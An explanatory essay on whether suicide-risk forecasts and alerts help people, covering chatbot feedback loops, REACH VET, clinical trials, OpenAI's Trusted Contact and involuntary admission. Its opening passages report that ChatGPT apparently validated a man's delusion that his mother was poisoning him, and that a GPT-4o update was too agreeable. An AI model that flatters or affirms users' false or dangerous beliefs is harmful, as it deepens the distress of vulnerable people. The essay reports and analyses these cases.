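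Delusions can build up in a similar way. Morrin describes a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In exchanges he had shared online, the chatbot appeared several times to validate his belief that his mother had poisoned him and was spying on him. If each of these replies made him more certain, his next message would have reflected a stronger belief.

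A company can also change the risk for all its users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that Adam and Alice used, and withdrew it within days because its replies were too agreeable. A hospital's risk model can become inaccurate over several years as its patients change, but a new version of a chatbot could make a forecast inaccurate overnight, even if the users and their problems stayed the same.

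Through this feedback, ChatGPT may have made Adam's suicidal thoughts worse even if, as OpenAI says, they began years before he used it. Earlier risk factors are evidence that the chatbot was not the only cause, but not that it had no effect. They are also part of the reason a vulnerable user needs safer replies than other people do.

Chatbot use and distress influence each other, which makes the effect of either hard to measure. By March 2025, Adam was allegedly spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. Those long hours might have deepened his distress or resulted from it, and a correlation between heavy use and harm can't distinguish these possibilities.

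Morrin proposes supervised experiments that would compare chatbots set to be more or less agreeable, or to end difficult conversations in different ways, and track the effects on users. Only low-risk behavioural studies would be acceptable, so the results might not apply to people in acute danger. But the experiments could show whether a style of reply makes people more distressed or more certain of a false belief. A company could then change that style for everyone without forecasting who was at risk.

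## Whether acting on an alert helps the person flagged

Some safeguards, such as changing how a chatbot replies to everyone, do not need alerts. Others depend on someone responding when software flags a person. A nurse might phone, a friend might get a text message, or the police might visit. An alert helps the person only if the response does, so even an accurate alert can be useless or harmful.

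Imagine a tool that flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom will attempt suicide within a year if nobody acts. The responses below are invented:

| Response | Attempts prevented | Attempts caused among the other 900 | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prevents a fifth of attempts and harms nobody | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Prevents a fifth, but leads 1% of the others to attempt suicide | 20 | 9 | 89 |
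| Prevents a fifth, but leads 3% of the others to attempt suicide | 20 | 27 | 107 |

The tool is equally accurate in every row. Choosing the people with the highest scores may not give the best result. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* suggests building models that predict which treatment would help a particular patient, and by how much.

### What REACH VET changed

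REACH VET, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is the best-known programme that acts on suicide forecasts. Since 2017, it has scored the VA's patients for suicide risk every month and flagged the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator tells the flagged patients' clinicians, who review their treatment and contact them to offer more help, such as a safety plan. By late 2025 the programme had identified more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

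*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared 40,816 flagged patients with 36,604 whom the model would have flagged in the years before the programme. It also used patients just below the threshold to account for other changes in VA care between the two periods.

Both comparisons were necessary because many people enter the top 0.1% around the time of a crisis and then improve anyway. The share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after. Similar patients had improved by 7 points before the programme existed, and patients just below the threshold improved by one point more after it began than before. Subtracting both leaves a 2-point improvement that the programme might explain.

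After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated these changes over six months:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per patient |
| Share of appointments missed | 1 point lower |
| New safety plan, among patients without a recent one | 8 points higher |
| Psychiatric admissions | 0.08 fewer per patient |
| Patients with a documented suicide attempt | 5 points lower |
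| Suicide deaths | No clear change |

The adjustment raised the estimate for attempts from 2 points to 5, which is surprising because the flagged groups from the two periods had almost the same average age and share of men. The smaller figure may be safer to rely on. But staff who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would hide part of the benefit.

Death records largely avoid that problem. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed a larger group for up to two years and found no association between the programme and suicide deaths. The estimated risk of suicide was 1.25 times the risk expected without the programme after one year (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 times after two (0.68 to 1.24). The two-year result is compatible with anything from a fall of almost a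 third to a rise of almost a quarter. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

Even a perfect response to every alert could prevent few of the VA's suicides, because the programme flags so few patients. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths among all VA patients, so saving every flagged patient would prevent about 2% of those deaths. A lower threshold would flag more of the patients who later die by suicide, but staff would have to divide their time among many more people. In late 2018, staff reached only about 61% of the patients the programme flagged.

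### Pop-ups that clinicians act on

An alert can also fail because a busy clinician ignores it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two alert designs in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, software estimated their chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up window or a small icon in the patient's record.

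Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk at 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the icon (4%). But they documented an assessment for only 63 of the 121, which is 22% of all 289 pop-up visits. A year earlier, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of similar visits to the same clinics.

The pop-up changed what clinicians did. Whether it helped patients is unknown, because the trial was too small to measure an effect on suicide attempts and had no group without an alert. Neither group had a recorded attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the following 30 days.

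The model's average predicted risk for these 561 patients was about 3.3%, which implies about 19 attempts, but the researchers found none. They relied on medical records and may have missed some, but the forecasts were probably far too high for neurology patients. If so, most of the pop-ups interrupted clinicians over people in little immediate danger.

### An offer of help that was followed by more self-harm

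Gregory Simon, whose team built some of the most accurate forecasting models, also led the largest trial of what to do after a patient is flagged. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports the results for 18,882 outpatients in four American health systems. They were selected because they had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on most days in a questionnaire, not because a model had forecast that they were at risk.

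The researchers randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or to an offer of one of two extra programmes, mostly delivered through online messages. In care management, staff regularly asked about suicide risk and encouraged patients to get follow-up care. Skills training used videos to teach four techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage intense emotions, and a coach sent encouraging messages. The percentages for self-harm include deaths:

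| Group | Took up the offer | Self-harm within 18 months | Risk relative to usual care (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | n/a | 3.1% | 1 |
| Care management | 31% | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 39% | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

If the difference for skills training is real, about one extra person self-harmed for every 120 people offered it. The lower end of the interval is close to 1, so the harm could be very small. The increase was also less clear under a broader definition of self-harm.

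Nobody knows why skills training might have done harm. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project* reports that self-harm was most common among people who started either programme but stopped within three months, and least common among those who actively declined. People may have felt that a few videos were a poor substitute for care, or they may have stopped because they were already getting worse. Patients chose whether to continue, so we can't tell from these differences which explanation is right.

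The care management results also weaken the economic case for forecasting. Ross and colleagues had assumed that follow-up phone calls prevent 17% of attempts, but the confidence interval for care management excludes a fall in self-harm of more than 16%. Phone calls may work better than messages, and low uptake may have hidden a benefit, since only 31% took part. If care management had halved self-harm among those participants, and they were at average risk, the whole group's rate would have fallen by about 16%.

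Simon still supports systematic efforts to find people at risk. Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggest, in an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), that the programmes may have failed because of how they were delivered rather than because of the therapies behind them. That is plausible, but an automated alert system would probably rely on the same kind of cheap, remote contact.

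### Safety plans and follow-up contact

More intensive help has had better results. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm* pooled six trials of individual therapy that also involved the family. After treatment, 17 of 318 adolescents (5.3%) attempted suicide, versus 35 of 317 (11.0%) in the comparison groups.

The evidence for brief contact is less consistent. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* describes a World Health Organization trial in which significantly fewer people died by suicide after brief intervention and contact than after usual treatment. Repeat attempts did not fall overall, though rates varied widely between sites. REACH VET, by contrast, had fewer documented attempts but no clear change in deaths, so a programme's effect on attempts does not reliably predict its effect on deaths.

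Safety plans are harder to judge because most programmes combine them with other help. *Group-Based Suicide Safety Planning and Skills Training for Veterans* reports a randomised trial in which 22 of 101 veterans in the group programme had some suicidal behaviour within a year, compared with 29 of 106 in usual treatment. That difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in actual attempts was clearer, at 15 compared with 28, but the researchers chose that comparison after the trial.

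A safety plan on a phone could in theory help someone during a short crisis. In *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues (2026) asked 99 high-risk patients in Madrid about their thoughts every day, and 55 of them had a safety plan in the app. The plan had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, but the study was not designed to test the plan, which might keep someone safe without changing their thoughts.

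Most trials in this research are small. Five of the eight completed trials in *Clinical Trial Evidence on Suicide Risk Assessment and Prevention Strategies* had fewer than 300 participants. Small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the published benefits may be larger than the real ones. Proper treatment soon after self-harm is still the best-supported response, but it is also the hardest to offer to everyone a program flags.

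### Telling a friend or a parent

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets users nominate an adult they know, whom the company notifies if software and then trained reviewers find a serious safety concern in what the user writes about self-harm. According to OpenAI, the nominee has a week to accept an invitation that describes the role, and either person can end the arrangement later. Before the company notifies the contact, ChatGPT suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. The company then tells the contact that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks them to check in, and links to advice on how to do so.

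The best part of this design is that it gives users a choice. Someone with an abusive partner can nominate a friend instead, and nobody gets an alert about an adult who never signed up. But isolated people may have nobody to nominate.

Low enrolment could easily limit the feature more than detection errors do. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 users in crisis have a contact, the software flags 90% of those users, reviewers confirm 90% of those flags, and half of the contacts see the message in time. About 20 of the 1,000 would benefit from a timely alert. A perfect detector would add two or three people, while doubling enrolment would add about 20.

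OpenAI justifies the feature with research showing that social connection protects people from suicide. That research is a reason to try the feature, but it isn't evidence that a notification from a company has the same effect. OpenAI's announcement includes no data on what happens after an alert. Comparing users who enrol with those who don't would not settle whether alerts help, because people with a friend they trust may already be safer.

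OpenAI also alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress, and Meta has similar alerts for searches and chatbot conversations. Parents can do more than a distant friend, such as staying with the child, making the home safer and arranging treatment. The trials of family-based therapy give some reason for optimism, but those families had joined a treatment programme, while an alerted parent may be frightened, angry or unsure what to do. A teenager also can't choose a different parent, and if the parent is the reason for the distress, the alert could make the child's situation worse.

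### When the response does harm

Police visits and involuntary admissions can do far more damage than an unwanted text message. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied emergency evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where police usually bring the person to hospital. Whichever doctor is available decides whether to admit them against their will. Some doctors admit 64% of the people they evaluate and others 93%, so whether a borderline patient is admitted depends largely on chance.

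The researchers used this variation to estimate the effect of admission on patients whom some doctors would admit and others would not, roughly 43% of the total. Admission raised these patients' risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by one percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. It also reduced their earnings and led more of them to use homeless shelters, without clearly improving their use of outpatient care or medication.

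Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, acknowledges that the effects probably differ elsewhere. The estimate also doesn't apply to patients whom nearly every doctor would admit. But a company that lowered its threshold for calling the police would mostly add borderline cases, which the study does cover.

Hospital care seems to help some people in immediate danger. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes an analysis of veterans' records in which admission was associated with fewer attempts among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day. The analysis found no such benefit for patients who had only suicidal thoughts or whose attempt was two to seven days earlier. U.S. Medicine's *No benefit from hospital stay for some suicidal veterans* reports the researchers' estimate that choosing whom to admit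 by expected benefit might cut attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%. The analysis was not a randomised trial, so the true gain could be smaller.

Fear of these responses may also keep people from asking for help. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which patients who felt coerced into hospital admission were more likely to attempt suicide later, though these patients may have been more unwell to begin with. In consultations, Saltz and Leibowicz heard that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minority groups who face more police violence. The consultations show that this fear exists but don't measure how many people avoid asking for help because of it.

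Even a discreet alert takes away some of the user's privacy, since a friend or parent learns that self-harm came up. A user who knows this may write less openly. Suppose that 100 users in danger would normally confide in a chatbot, and that alerts would prevent an attempt by one in ten of them. If 20 stopped confiding, the alerts would prevent eight attempts instead of ten. If the conversations themselves had also been preventing an attempt by one in ten, alerts would do more harm than good once over half of the users stopped confiding.

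People can also die when nobody is alerted. OpenAI had no parental alerts when Adam Raine died, so his parents could not have received one. Under the decision formula for clinics, preventing one death justifies a great many unnecessary calls from a parent or friend, but far fewer unnecessary police visits.

### How to test a response

The VA has run something close to a randomised test of whether acting on an alert helps patients taking opioids. Its STORM program ranks these patients by their risk of an overdose or suicide-related event. The VA first required teams of clinicians to review the care of the top 1%, then extended the requirement to the top 5%, with medical centres randomly assigned to start at different times. Chance therefore partly decided which patients between the two thresholds got a mandatory review.

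The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) reports preliminary results that mandatory case review was associated with fewer deaths from any cause over the next 127 days. But AHRQ's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* summarises a later analysis in which review increased the odds of death among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. The second result concerns only one subgroup and could be due to chance. If it is confirmed, reviewing flagged patients can help most of them but endanger others.

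A trial of suicide forecasts is also under way in the mental health clinics of three American health systems. Clinics start using one of Simon's models in random order, as described in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025). The main outcome is the rate of suicide attempts in the 90 and 180 days after an appointment. These clinics already offer screening and safety plans, so the trial will show what a forecast adds to fairly good care.

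OpenAI could run a similar experiment with Trusted Contact. When people sign up, it could ask them to consent to random assignment in some borderline cases, just below the point where reviewers now send a notification. OpenAI would notify the contact in half of these cases, and in the other half the chatbot would only encourage the user to reach out. Everyone would still get crisis numbers, and any case that leads to a notification today would still lead to one.

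If 4% of these users attempted suicide within a year, a trial would need about 17,000 people to detect a one-fifth reduction in attempts, by a standard sample-size formula. Detecting the same reduction in deaths, at a yearly rate of 0.3%, would take about 240,000. Few hospitals could recruit that many people. ChatGPT has enough users in crisis, but getting them to enrol would be difficult.

Several other things stand in the way:

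- **Outcomes.** A chatbot company rarely learns who attempts suicide, so users would have to let researchers link their accounts to health and death records. An alert may also lead a friend to take someone to hospital, so recorded self-harm could rise even if the person is safer.
- **Consent.** Asking for permission can change what people disclose. In Simon's trial, software assigned patients from their records before anyone contacted them, as *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* explains. Vanderbilt's ethics board waived consent altogether. Both are easier to defend for an extra offer of care than for a message to someone's family.
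- **Liability.** A company may fear being sued over a death in the group without alerts. Saltz and Leibowicz say that legal worries and competition already limit what AI companies share with each other.

A California law may allow another test. From July 2027, a chatbot company that detects an imminent threat to a child's life must either alert a parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If the law lets the company decide which to do, the company could choose at random whenever neither option is clearly better for the child, then compare outcomes for the two groups.
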